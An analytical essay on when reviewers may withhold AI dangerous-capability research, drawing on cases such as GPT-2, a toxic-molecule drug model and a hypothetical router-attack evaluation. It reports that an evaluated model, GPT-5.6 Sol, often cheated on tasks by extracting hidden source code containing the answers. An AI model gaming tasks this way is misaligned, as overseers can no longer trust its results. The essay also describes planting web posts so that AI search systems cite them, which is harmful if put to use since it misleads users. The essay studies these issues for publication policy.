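# When reviewers may withhold AI dangerous-capability research: predicted misuse and diplomatic harm

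## Who reviews dangerous-capability research and what they can withhold

Dangerous-capability research measures how far an AI system can help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, building a biological weapon or manipulating opinion on a large scale. AI companies test their own models, and government institutes, universities and nonprofits also run these tests. Defenders such as power companies need the results to prepare for attacks they might not otherwise know are possible, but some of the same results would help attackers. Partly for that reason, researchers often need approval before they publish, and reviewers sometimes refuse it.

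Reviewers might refuse publication because they predict that third parties will misuse the work, or because they fear it will damage relations between states. Whether either reason justifies refusal depends a good deal on who is objecting and which part of the work they want to withhold.

A dangerous-capability finding is a research result about an AI system's ability to do something that could cause serious harm, together with the methods and materials behind that result. A reviewer is anyone, other than the authors, whose approval or advice affects whether the finding is published. Withholding covers outright refusal, delay, redaction (cutting passages) and managed access (release to vetted people under agreed conditions).

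### What a finding consists of

Suppose an evaluator at a small nonprofit tests a publicly available AI model against a common industrial router, which connects factory or waterworks machinery to a network. The model takes over the router in 12 of 40 attempts. The evaluator's draft report includes that rate, the method, and transcripts that reveal flaws in the router's software that the manufacturer has not yet patched.

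The headline result is the 12 in 40. The router report also has a task description, which covers which router the model attacked, what access it had at the start, and what counted as taking over. The prompts are the instructions the evaluator typed, and the tooling is the software that let the model run commands and try again after a failure. The transcripts are complete logs of the attempts, including the commands that worked. Some findings also come with a dataset of test problems, and a few come with model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and strip out its safeguards. The router report would include weights only if the evaluator had trained a special version of the model to attack routers better.

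Some of these parts would help an attacker much more than others. He would learn from the success rate that an attack is worth trying, but almost nothing about how to carry it out. With the transcripts, he could probably repeat the successful attacks line by line without using the AI model. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and research groups, similarly divides AI research into insights, data, model, code and the interface through which people use the model, and points out that researchers can release each separately and in more or less detail. Its guidance also warns that merely announcing a new capability could sometimes be dangerous.

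Cutting details of the method can also hurt honest readers, because a headline result can depend heavily on them. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests models from the large developers, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with an error range of 13 to 11,400 hours, when it excluded those attempts. METR published all three estimates and called none of them robust. If a reviewer had cut the discussion of cheating and kept only one estimate, that number would have been nearly worthless to readers.

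Withholding a finding also differs from withholding a model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications", so the public got the finding without the full model. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) recounts the dispute that followed, in which the researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that the decision was either futile or a way to create hype. Governments can hold back models too. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the US Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, in 2026.

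The router case is the reverse of GPT-2 because the model is already public and the reviewer is deciding whether to withhold the report. If the reviewer suppresses it, an attacker can still use the model against a router. He would lack only the knowledge that this works about three times in ten and any shortcuts in the transcripts. Arguments for withholding a dangerous model therefore do not automatically apply to a report about one.

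### Who the reviewers are

An employer's power comes from the employment contract and its confidentiality policies, and the employer can dismiss a researcher as a last resort. Some employers make the review explicit. Google's policy, as Whittlestone and Ovadya quote it, is not to release research "without first reviewing the potential risks for abuse", and the factors Google considers include the scale of the benefit against the downside and the options for mitigation.

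OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of passing information about the internal design of its models to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI cited violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, claimed that the real offence was putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interest. The dispute concerned private messages rather than a blocked paper, but an employer could use the same policies to dismiss an author who published without permission.

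A developer has authority over an outside tester only through a contract, which the tester usually signs in exchange for access to the model. METR had access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards, and to the model's raw reasoning text, under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the resulting post. METR wrote that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. It also wrote that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should therefore not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

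Later contracts set more detailed terms for publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, with an agreed right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. Under the terms quoted by the commentator thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal. Transluce, another assessor in the same programme, cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists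 a protocol for "publication and responsible disclosure periods", which suggests that OpenAI has some say over when findings are published.

The Apollo terms are better for authors than METR's were because they rule out, in writing, one bad reason for withholding material. But they still let the developer ask authors to remove the evidence for a conclusion and keep the conclusion itself, which would then be easy to dismiss.

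Government offices draw on several kinds of authority. They can give orders to their own staff, which is how White House officials could halt the public reports of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI-testing unit, in June 2026, as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes. The law also gives them control over classified information. In the United States, only officials with the right training and legal authority can decide to disclose it, and Partnership on AI notes that they can release all of it, part of it, or none. The rule is stricter for nuclear weapons information, which is "born secret", meaning classified by default until a formal evaluation clears it. Some have speculated that such a blanket restriction is unconstitutional. Not every government office with expertise has such power, though. Transformer reports that nobody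 in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

Journals and conferences control only what they themselves publish. In 2012, *Nature* considered redacting parts of a paper on bird flu. In 2018, another journal published a synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, over the objections of microbiologists who feared it would help someone recreate smallpox. Venues can also require disclosure. In one of Partnership on AI's hypothetical cases, a team decides that its training data is too risky to publish, and a conference then rejects its paper because all data must be public.

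An advisory board can only give advice. Partnership on AI has suggested a standing pool of experts, bound by non-disclosure agreements, to advise on hard publication decisions. The pool would include security specialists, social scientists and science-fiction writers. Authors could ignore its advice, but in practice they might have to follow it if a funder or journal decided to act on it.

The table applies these powers to the router report.

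| Reviewer | Source of power | What it could do to the router report |
|---|---|---|
| Employer (the nonprofit) | Employment contract and confidentiality policy | Refuse, delay or cut any part; dismiss an evaluator who publishes anyway |
| Developer of the tested model | Contract, usually in return for special access | Probably very little, since the model is public; under a non-disclosure agreement, block whatever rests on non-public information |
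| Government office | Law on classified information; command over its own staff | Mostly ask, unless the evaluator works for the government or used classified material |
| Journal or conference | Control of the venue | Reject the report or demand cuts; the evaluator can post it elsewhere |
| Advisory board | Advice alone | Recommend cuts, which bind nobody until another reviewer adopts them |

One organisation can appear in more than one row. OpenAI is the employer when its own researchers write a paper and the tested developer when METR's researchers do, so authors at the two organisations differ in their freedom to publish the same result.

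### Dual-use research and information hazards

Reviewers often explain their decisions using two concepts. Dual-use research is research done for a legitimate purpose whose results could also do harm. Nearly all security testing fits that description, so the label alone does little to distinguish one study from another. The life sciences have a narrower category, dual-use research of concern. Nonlinear, an organisation that compiled a reading guide on the subject, quotes the definition, which covers work that, on current understanding, one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge or products "that could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to public health and safety. The word "directly" narrows the category considerably. The router transcripts would plausibly meet an equivalent test for computer security, but the figure of 12 in 40 would not, because nobody could use it to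 carry out an attack.

The other concept, the information hazard, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom set aside the harm that false information can do.

He sorted the hazards in two ways, and his first sorting is by the form in which the information travels. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea without the details; Bostrom's example is the thought of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, and he noted that merely demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to try. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent option, even one already in the open literature, because an adversary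 faces a vast number of ways to do harm and has to search among them. (The remaining forms are template, signaling and evocation hazards. They concern examples that others imitate, what a message reveals about its sender, and the effect of a vivid presentation, and they matter less for test results.)

The router report contains all three main forms. The transcripts are a data hazard. The success rate is an idea hazard, though a mild one if attackers already assume that AI models can break into routers. A press release announcing that industrial routers are the weak point would be an attention hazard, even if every flaw were already in a public database. Nonlinear's guide quotes an argument that the details are not always the dangerous part, because the insight that something could in principle serve as a weapon may be harder to reach than the steps after it, and many would-be attackers are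 not sophisticated enough to reach it alone.

Bostrom also sorts information hazards by their effect, which makes the concept very broad. His categories include enemy hazards, where information strengthens someone who may attack us; intellectual property hazards, where a rival firm learns something valuable; and embarrassment. So a company that calls a finding an information hazard may be using the term correctly while worrying only about its competitors. Diplomatic harm has no category of its own. Bostrom wrote that he was not trying to determine how common or serious the harms he listed are, or how they compare with the benefits of information.

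He also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. It is unclear how often this happens, since, according to one argument in Nonlinear's guide, we hear about failed attempts but never about information that was successfully suppressed.

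### The stated ground and the real one

Misuse is the ground that reviewers of this research can most easily defend in public. They may also cite diplomatic harm. Political harm, meaning embarrassment or trouble for a government at home, is a different matter and one that officials have less reason to admit to. Commercial interest covers trade secrets, which contracts openly protect, and bad publicity, which they mostly do not. Then there is scientific quality. Forty attempts is a small sample, and a standard 95% interval around the router result runs from roughly 18% to 45%, so a journal could reasonably ask for more attempts. A reviewer who objects both that the result is unsound and that it is dangerous has some explaining to do, though, because an unsound success rate gives an attacker little to rely on. (The flaws in the transcripts could still be real.)

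There is good reason to doubt the stated ground for withholding research, because the same cut often serves several purposes. Partnership on AI lists, among the things that could go wrong, a company claiming that its restrictive release policy is about responsibility when it is really meant to protect intellectual property. Whittlestone and Ovadya worry about laboratories using misuse "as an excuse" to keep advances to themselves. Misuse is also an unusually hard reason to check. A reviewer who explained exactly how an attacker would use the withheld material would reveal that material, so outsiders have to accept a summary.

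Direct evidence of a hidden motive is rare and usually second-hand. In *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, Landymore relays a *Wired* report that OpenAI had grown guarded about publishing research on AI's possible damage to the economy, and that at least two employees had left in frustration. Jason Kwon, a strategy executive, answered in an internal message that the company should not avoid hard subjects but, as "an actor in the world", had to take responsibility for outcomes. Although the case concerns economic research rather than dangerous-capability research, it shows that a critic could see caution as commercial while the company sincerely regards it as responsible, and both may be partly right.

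Authors also have a stake in the decision. Partnership on AI points out that publishing helps researchers' careers and reputations, while an overcautious reviewer can always "err on the side of caution" and leave safe, useful work unpublished. An evaluator who insists that the router transcripts are harmless is therefore not neutral either.

The cuts a reviewer requests are often better evidence of their motive than the reason they give. In the router case, a reviewer concerned about misuse would probably ask to cut the transcripts first, care much less about the success rate, and drop most of the requests once router owners had installed a patch. A request to delete the success rate and the model's name but leave the commands in place would look like concern for the developer's reputation. This inference is not certain, since a careless reviewer can cut the wrong thing in good faith. Even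 if a developer asks the evaluator to remove the transcripts because it is worried about headlines, removing them may still be the right decision, since they contain unpatched flaws.

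## Predicted misuse as a ground for withholding

A reviewer who withholds a finding because someone might misuse it is making a prediction, and the prediction has several parts that can fail separately. The argument needs all of these premises:

1. Someone willing to do harm would see the finding.
2. That person could not readily get the same information elsewhere.
3. They could use it.
4. The use would cause serious harm.
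5. The added harm would exceed what defenders gain from publication.

A reviewer need not be certain of any of these claims, because a small chance of a very large harm can matter. But the reviewer needs some reason to believe each one, and "someone could misuse this" only addresses whether an attacker could use the information.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers or defenders more. They list the factors that decide this on each side, which cover most of what a reviewer would have to check.

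### What attackers gain

Few criminals read technical reports, so a reviewer can easily imagine an audience that does not exist. This is a good objection to withholding obscure work, but not work that reaches the news. Shevlane and Dafoe call this factor receptiveness. It depends on how attentive attackers are and how much they understand, as well as how much the publication discloses, through what channel, and how it presents the material. A reviewer's worry about the audience may therefore justify only a less striking title and no press release, rather than withholding the work.

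The most common reply to a cautious reviewer is that the information will get out anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession, meaning that the attacker would acquire the knowledge even without the publication. The attacker might discover it independently, get it from other attackers, or read it in another research group's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe accept the first two routes as reasons to expect less harm from publication, but warn that reviewers should consider all the likely attackers, not just the most capable. A gang of fraudsters, for example, probably lacks the researchers a state may have to do the work itself. The paper's contents also matter, because many people could rebuild a model from a description but few could have had the original idea.

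They reject the argument that a researcher may as well publish because another group soon will. A researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten laboratories each publish because the other nine would, the information gets out even though none of them judged it safe. For the same reason, they would disregard the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature.

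That rule suits someone writing policy for a whole field, but it is awkward for a reviewer who controls only one nonprofit's reports. If another team has already posted the same material, cutting it makes the report less useful to honest readers and protects nobody. A sensible compromise would be to consider what is already public and ignore guesses about what others might publish later.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are skilled enough to use a finding but could not have produced it themselves. This answers the objection that anyone able to use a finding could also have produced it. The width of the zone varies. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, publication helps even very capable attackers. If the publication includes ready-made attack code, almost anyone can use it.

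Different parts of a publication help different people. A scientific insight mostly helps capable people who could not quite have reached it on their own. Code mostly helps less capable people, because experts could write their own from the paper. Model weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. The risk of misuse also depends on sufficiency, which is how much of what an attacker needs is in the publication, and transferability, which is how easily someone can use defensive knowledge for attack. For example, a detector's design can show how to evade it.

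Since 2020, AI coding models have probably lowered the skill needed to misuse a published method, because someone who cannot turn a description of the method into working software can now ask a model to do it. The models also make it easier to discover the method independently, which weakens the case for withholding it. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

The severity of a predicted harm can be a reason to withhold research before misuse is proven, but it is not enough on its own. Reviewers can always imagine a terrible use, and a sceptic can fairly say that a laboratory demonstration is a long way from a disaster. But for some harms, such as an epidemic, proof may come only once the harm has happened. Severity is still not enough because, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, higher stakes amplify the effect of disclosure in both directions. A flaw in Facebook matters more than a flaw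 in a small website because attackers could do more with it, but also because fixing it protects more people.

### What defenders gain

The standard argument for disclosure is that defenders cannot fix what they do not know about. The strength of this argument depends first on what they already know. A paper warning of the one obvious way to misuse a technology is redundant, but if a system has many hidden weaknesses, pointing out one can be very valuable. Some defenders would also make the discovery without help. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and so might well discover a relevant insight before attackers did.

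The next factors are whether defenders can understand and apply the research, and how many more people would start working on a solution because of it. An effective solution also has to exist. That depends on whether the weakness is superficial or part of how the system fundamentally works, whether defenders can detect the attack, and whether detection is enough to stop it. Some attacks would overwhelm any defence. A centrifuge blueprint, for instance, helps a country enrich uranium but does not help its neighbour build a better bunker.

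Finally, someone has to put the solution in place, which is easy if one company can change its website and hard if millions of people have to act. In 2003 a computer-security researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. He said the only completely effective remedy was to stop using master keys.

This framework covers only security. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories, and say the framework should be one input to a decision. So a reviewer who establishes all five premises has shown that publication would make people less safe on balance, but that is not quite enough to show that it would do more harm than good.

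### Why software flaws are a special case

People who argue for open publication of AI research often borrow from computer security, where researchers usually tell the manufacturer about a flaw, wait for a patch and then publish. By the factors above, this works because publication helps defenders much more than it helps attackers. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many devices install it automatically. Attackers would also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, since software has a constant supply of flaws.

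Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that this carries over to AI, because misuse of AI often exploits how people deal with each other. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. A bank could in principle run a detector on its calls, but this might require surveillance and a lot of computing power, and the detector would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also train their systems against detectors. Grover is a model built to write fake news so that researchers could study it. When its developers filtered its articles through a detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect.

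They tentatively conclude that publication would worsen security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it does in computer security. But their main examples are fake text and cloned voices. A finding that an AI model can break into routers is about software flaws, so most of the usual reasons for disclosing such flaws still apply. Whether defenders can patch the target matters much more than whether the attacker used AI.

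### The router report, part by part

The table shows how the premises apply to the router report from the earlier example, assuming the manufacturer has not yet issued a patch.

| Part | Could an attacker get it anyway? | What could he do with it? | What would defenders gain? | Does the ground hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (12 in 40) | Yes, by testing the public model | Decide that the attack is worth trying | Owners learn that the threat is real | No |
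| Name of the router | Perhaps, by testing many devices | Search in the right place | Owners learn whether they are exposed | Hard to say |
| Prompts | Probably, by trial and error | Save some time | Other evaluators can check the result | Probably not |
| Tooling | Yes, if he can program | Attack other devices too | Other evaluators can check the result | Perhaps |
| Transcripts | Yes, with some effort | Repeat the attack without the model | The manufacturer can write a patch | Yes |

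Publishing the transcripts before the patch would add some harm and very little protection. The harm is smaller than it looks, because an attacker could produce a transcript himself. If the model succeeds three times in ten and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give him about a 97% chance of at least one success. But he would need a router to practise on and the tooling to run the model, and if a company hosts the model, it might notice what he is doing. Published transcripts would spare him all of that, and would also help people who can copy commands but do nothing else. The protection is small because the manufacturer is almost the only defender who needs the transcripts, and the evaluator can send them privately.

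Predicted misuse does not justify withholding the success rate, because an attacker could measure it with a few dozen attempts, while a waterworks manager who reads it has a reason to check the equipment. Whether to name the router is the hardest decision, because attackers and owners would both use the name to find out which machines are vulnerable.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 is a well-documented test of a misuse prediction, although the company withheld a model rather than a finding. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own account. The company feared that people would use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abusive posts on social media. It also thought GPT-2 might make disinformation campaigns cheaper, but was unsure how to characterise that risk.

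OpenAI had built the model in four sizes, measured by the number of weights, or parameters, and larger versions tended to write more coherently. It released the 124-million-parameter version in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full version, with about 1.5 billion, in November. In May it also released a dataset of outputs from all four sizes so that others could build detectors. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the delay was meant to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

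OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found discussion of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI believed that press coverage of the original announcement had prompted it. If so, the company's warning had helped to create the audience it was worried about. OpenAI could learn much less this way about skilled groups such as state-backed hackers, who do not plan in public, but it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

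It is hard to say how much this counts against the prediction. The public did not have the two larger models for the first six months, so one would expect quiet forums whether the danger was imaginary or withholding worked. Solaiman and colleagues published their final version alongside the full model, so they could not report how people later used it.

The assumption that attackers could not get GPT-2 elsewhere held up less well. Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, built and published their own version, partly to show that an attacker could do the same. Spammers who could not have built a copy themselves could then download theirs. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish it after talking to researchers. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI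 had already described GPT-2 and released the smaller model, and motivated people could reproduce the rest. Publishing the finding had removed much of the protection that withholding the model could offer. Leaks can also remove that protection. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that someone leaked the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, 12 days after the company offered it through a hosted service in 2022.

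Other critics disputed how withholding affects the balance between attackers and defenders. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, at first said such models were not dangerous. When his team published one, he said they were dangerous and should therefore be open, so that researchers had the tools to guard against misuse. Rowan Zellers defended the publication of Grover on similar grounds, although for a time his team gave the larger weights only to researchers who asked by email. Gokaslan compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so common for software flaws. That comparison is weaker than it sounds because, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, a month is enough when a manufacturer is writing a patch, but no one was preparing a similar fix to stop readers from believing fake news.

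### The drug-discovery model

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three co-authors published a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* about turning a drug-discovery model towards toxic molecules. The work began when Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak at a conference about how its technology could be misused. The company's scientists tried misusing their model, and in less than six hours it proposed 40,000 candidate toxic molecules. These included known chemical-warfare agents and new molecules that the model predicted to be more toxic than the known ones.

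The authors reported that this had worked, how long it took and the scale of the output. They made the details of their approach available to peer reviewers but not to readers. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they had also decided not to narrow down the list or test any of the substances. In the slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, co-author Ekins says that Spiez approved the text before submission and that the journal's editor and reviewers then removed further details "even after we self censored it". That is one author's account, and it does not identify what they removed.

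Here too, reviewers need to consider the idea and the molecules separately. The researchers wrote that in decades of work in the field, they had never considered the possibility of misuse. If specialists had missed it, some attackers presumably had too, so publishing the headline result was a real hazard. But regulators may well have missed it for the same reason, which made the warning more valuable. The researchers wanted to raise awareness, as King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* reports, and they later briefed the White House science office. Publishing the molecules would have added little to the warning, and governments could have asked to see them privately.

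Critics doubted that the work gave attackers much. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the threat unreasonable, "as if we didn't already have enough" chemical-warfare agents. His point is that an attacker who can already look up a nerve agent has little need for a new one. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what looks possible in theory may not work in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins replied, in effect, that generating candidates so quickly could still speed up the process. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, attributes the hazard to how easily the team redirected the model, and notes that nobody had made or tested the molecules.

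If the practical obstacles are as large as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks, publication was less dangerous than the authors feared, but the warning was also less urgent. She did say that regulation might be premature. Ekins, whose doubts are different, credits the publication in his slides with more engagement on dual use, but then asks whether it should have happened at all.

### An argument for publication in 2026

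*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues for its own publication. The team studied AI search, in which a system such as Perplexity or ChatGPT Search reads web pages and writes an answer with citations. They invented a concept, posted articles about it on ordinary public websites and asked ten AI-search platforms about it. Eight of the platforms cited the articles within seven days. The authors acknowledge that anyone who wants to plant claims in AI answers could learn from this.

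The paper gives three reasons for publishing anyway. First, companies already sell this kind of visibility. Second, the measurements are likely to help defenders more than manipulators, who can already buy the know-how. Third, without the measurements, researchers, platforms and policymakers could not judge how serious the problem is. The research team will not release its templates for generating articles, or other tools that would make misuse easier. It also reported the weakness to all ten platforms, and six acknowledged the report.

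The commercial argument is a good kind of argument because it concerns what manipulators can already get, not what some other researcher might publish, but the evidence for it is weaker. Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 providers but collected only advertising claims, which they did not verify. They then paid one vendor $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The vendor delivered 13 posts within 28 minutes, and within another hour Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant, had cited one of them and repeated its invented details. Liu and colleagues call this a single case. It shows that someone can buy the service and that it worked once, on a topic with no competing information.

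Vendors may not already know what Liu and colleagues measured. The paper maps which websites each platform tends to cite and how hard it is for a new account to post on 22 publishing sites. It also reports that a single article on a favoured site got noticed sooner than matched articles elsewhere, which took at least 20 posts. A manipulator could use these results to spend money more effectively. The claim that defenders benefit more is plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

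Still, Shevlane and Dafoe's factors mostly favour publication. A few companies run the platforms and can change how their systems choose sources without asking millions of users to do anything, which makes the problem much more like a software flaw than a cloned voice. The companies also need the measurements to know which sources to check first. They do not yet have a proven fix. The paper suggests drawing on a wider range of sources and watching for sudden bursts of new posts, but its authors say they have tested neither.

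## Weighing harms that have not yet happened

A reviewer who accepts that someone could misuse a finding still has to decide whether the added harm would exceed the benefit to defenders. The reviewer can multiply each harm and benefit by its probability and compare the totals, but at least one of the probabilities is usually a guess, and the answer can depend entirely on that guess.

### The comparison in figures

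The hardest choice in the router report was whether to name the router. Suppose that only one kind of incident matters, an attack on factories and waterworks that costs $500 million, and that it has a 1% chance of happening in the next year if the evaluator leaves the name out. Naming the router would lead some owners to disconnect or repair their machines sooner, which lowers that chance. It would also tell some attackers where to look, which raises it. So the comparison is between:

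- expected gain = existing chance × share of it that earlier repair removes × loss
- expected cost = chance that publication adds × loss

All the figures here are invented. If earlier repair removes a fifth of the 1% chance of a $500 million loss, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.2 × $500 million, or $1 million. If publication adds 0.2 percentage points to that chance, the expected cost is 0.002 × $500 million, also $1 million. The gain and cost are equal, so a small change in either would make one larger than the other, and nobody knows the added chance that precisely. In the table, the added chance ranges from a tenth of the first guess to ten times it.

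| Chance that publication adds | Expected cost | Expected gain | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 points | $100,000 | $1 million | $900,000 in favour of publishing |
| 0.2 points | $1 million | $1 million | Even |
| 2 points | $10 million | $1 million | $9 million against publishing |

A reviewer could defend any of these three rows, and counting incidents will not show which is right. Reliably telling a 1% chance from a 1.2% chance that way would take roughly 43,000 reports that named the product and another 43,000 comparable reports that did not.

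The $500 million cancels out because, as Shevlane and Dafoe noted, higher stakes raise both the expected harm that publication causes and the expected harm it prevents. Publication reduces expected harm whenever it adds less to the chance of an incident than it removes. Severity affects the answer only if publication makes possible a worse incident than the ones defenders already face.

A reviewer who is unsure which of the three figures in the table is right could average them. If they are equally likely, the average added chance is 0.74 percentage points and the expected cost is $3.7 million, so the reviewer should withhold the name. But nine-tenths of that average comes from the top figure, so the decision depends largely on how pessimistic that figure is.

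Repair can at most remove the existing 1% chance of an attack, a gain of $5 million, while publication could in principle add much more than one point to that chance. This favours withholding when attacks are rare. But if the existing chance were 10%, the same one-fifth cut would be worth $10 million, and publishing would be at least as good as withholding in every row of the table. So if AI models make attacks on routers more common, a reviewer who relies on last year's judgement may decide wrongly.

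### Deciding without a reliable number

One response is a strict precautionary rule, which would withhold any finding that might contribute to serious harm until its authors show that it will not. The reviewer would not have to estimate the added chance of harm, but authors cannot prove that nobody will misuse their work, so the rule would block even the bare success rate of 12 in 40. The rule would also both forbid and require publishing the router's name, because an attack on a waterworks might result either from publishing it or from leaving the owners unwarned.

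A narrower version makes more sense. It would apply only where the worst result of publishing is far worse than the worst result of withholding. That could cover a pathogen recipe, if defenders could do little with it. It would not cover the router, because publishing and withholding could each lead to the same incident.

Another response is to set a minimum standard of evidence, so that a reviewer counts a predicted harm only if there is something to support it. In the router case this would probably rule out the 2-point figure, which nobody has tried to justify. The standard should also apply to the authors' claims about benefits. If the evaluator says that owners will act on the warning, the reviewer can fairly ask whether owners acted on previous ones.

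Proof of an unprecedented disaster would come too late, but reviewers can gather evidence earlier about the steps leading to it. A reviewer could give one group of moderately skilled volunteers the router report with the name and another group the report without it, then compare how quickly each group breaks into a test machine. This would measure how much the name helps, which reviewers would otherwise have to guess, though they still would not know how many criminals read technical reports.

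High stakes may justify accepting weaker evidence, but the reviewer should always have to identify who would use the information and which step it would make easier.

The last response is to wait when in doubt, because a reviewer can release a withheld report next month but cannot recall a published one. Using the invented figures, suppose the reviewer thinks that 0.02 and 2 points are equally likely. Publishing now loses about $4 million on average, and refusing for good neither gains nor loses anything. If a three-month wait would reveal which figure is right, the reviewer could publish in the good case, gaining $900,000, and refuse in the bad one. That is worth $450,000 on average, or about $340,000 if the delay uses up a quarter of a year's benefit. Waiting therefore beats both alternatives, but only because the reviewer learns something. If the reviewer learns nothing, the decision will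 be the same after three months, and the owners will have gone without the warning in the meantime.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. If an attacker poisons a town's water in the second month of a delay, publishing in the third does not help the people who drank it. A report on an AI model is also most useful while people are still using that model, so a long enough delay amounts to refusing publication.

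Reviewers are also less likely to learn of harm caused by withholding a report than by publishing one. After an attack, investigators may find a copy of a published report on the attacker's computer, and the reviewer who approved it will hear about it, although attackers rarely say where they got their ideas. But if a withheld report would have prevented the attack, probably nobody will make the connection. A reviewer who is too cautious therefore gets little evidence of the mistake and may go on making it for years.

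### The hydrogen-bomb article

All of these arguments came up in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its editors asked the Department of Energy to check the draft's technical accuracy. Officials replied that parts of the draft were secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

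The government wanted a prior restraint, an order that stops a publication before it appears. American courts apply a heavy presumption against such orders. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decisions about the Vietnam War. Two justices in that case had proposed asking whether publication would cause grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the United States, which is a demanding standard of evidence, at least in principle.

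Judge Robert Warren did not think that the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because that takes large, sophisticated industry and a team of good scientists. He thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster by helping it avoid some dead ends. He noted that French physicists had overlooked a basic point about chain reactions in the late 1930s, and that no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Twenty-six years after the first American test, only five countries had the hydrogen bomb. He answered the argument that others would get it eventually by saying that time itself could matter a great deal.

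He then compared the two mistakes he could make and called the difference between them the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court or legislature could correct that. Wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He also thought the order would do the public little harm, because people could debate nuclear policy without the technical details. He offered the parties mediation, but it did not resolve the dispute, and he issued the injunction.

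His point about the technical details is the strongest part of the reasoning. The magazine wanted to argue that government secrecy was futile, and could have made most of that argument without the passages officials wanted to cut.

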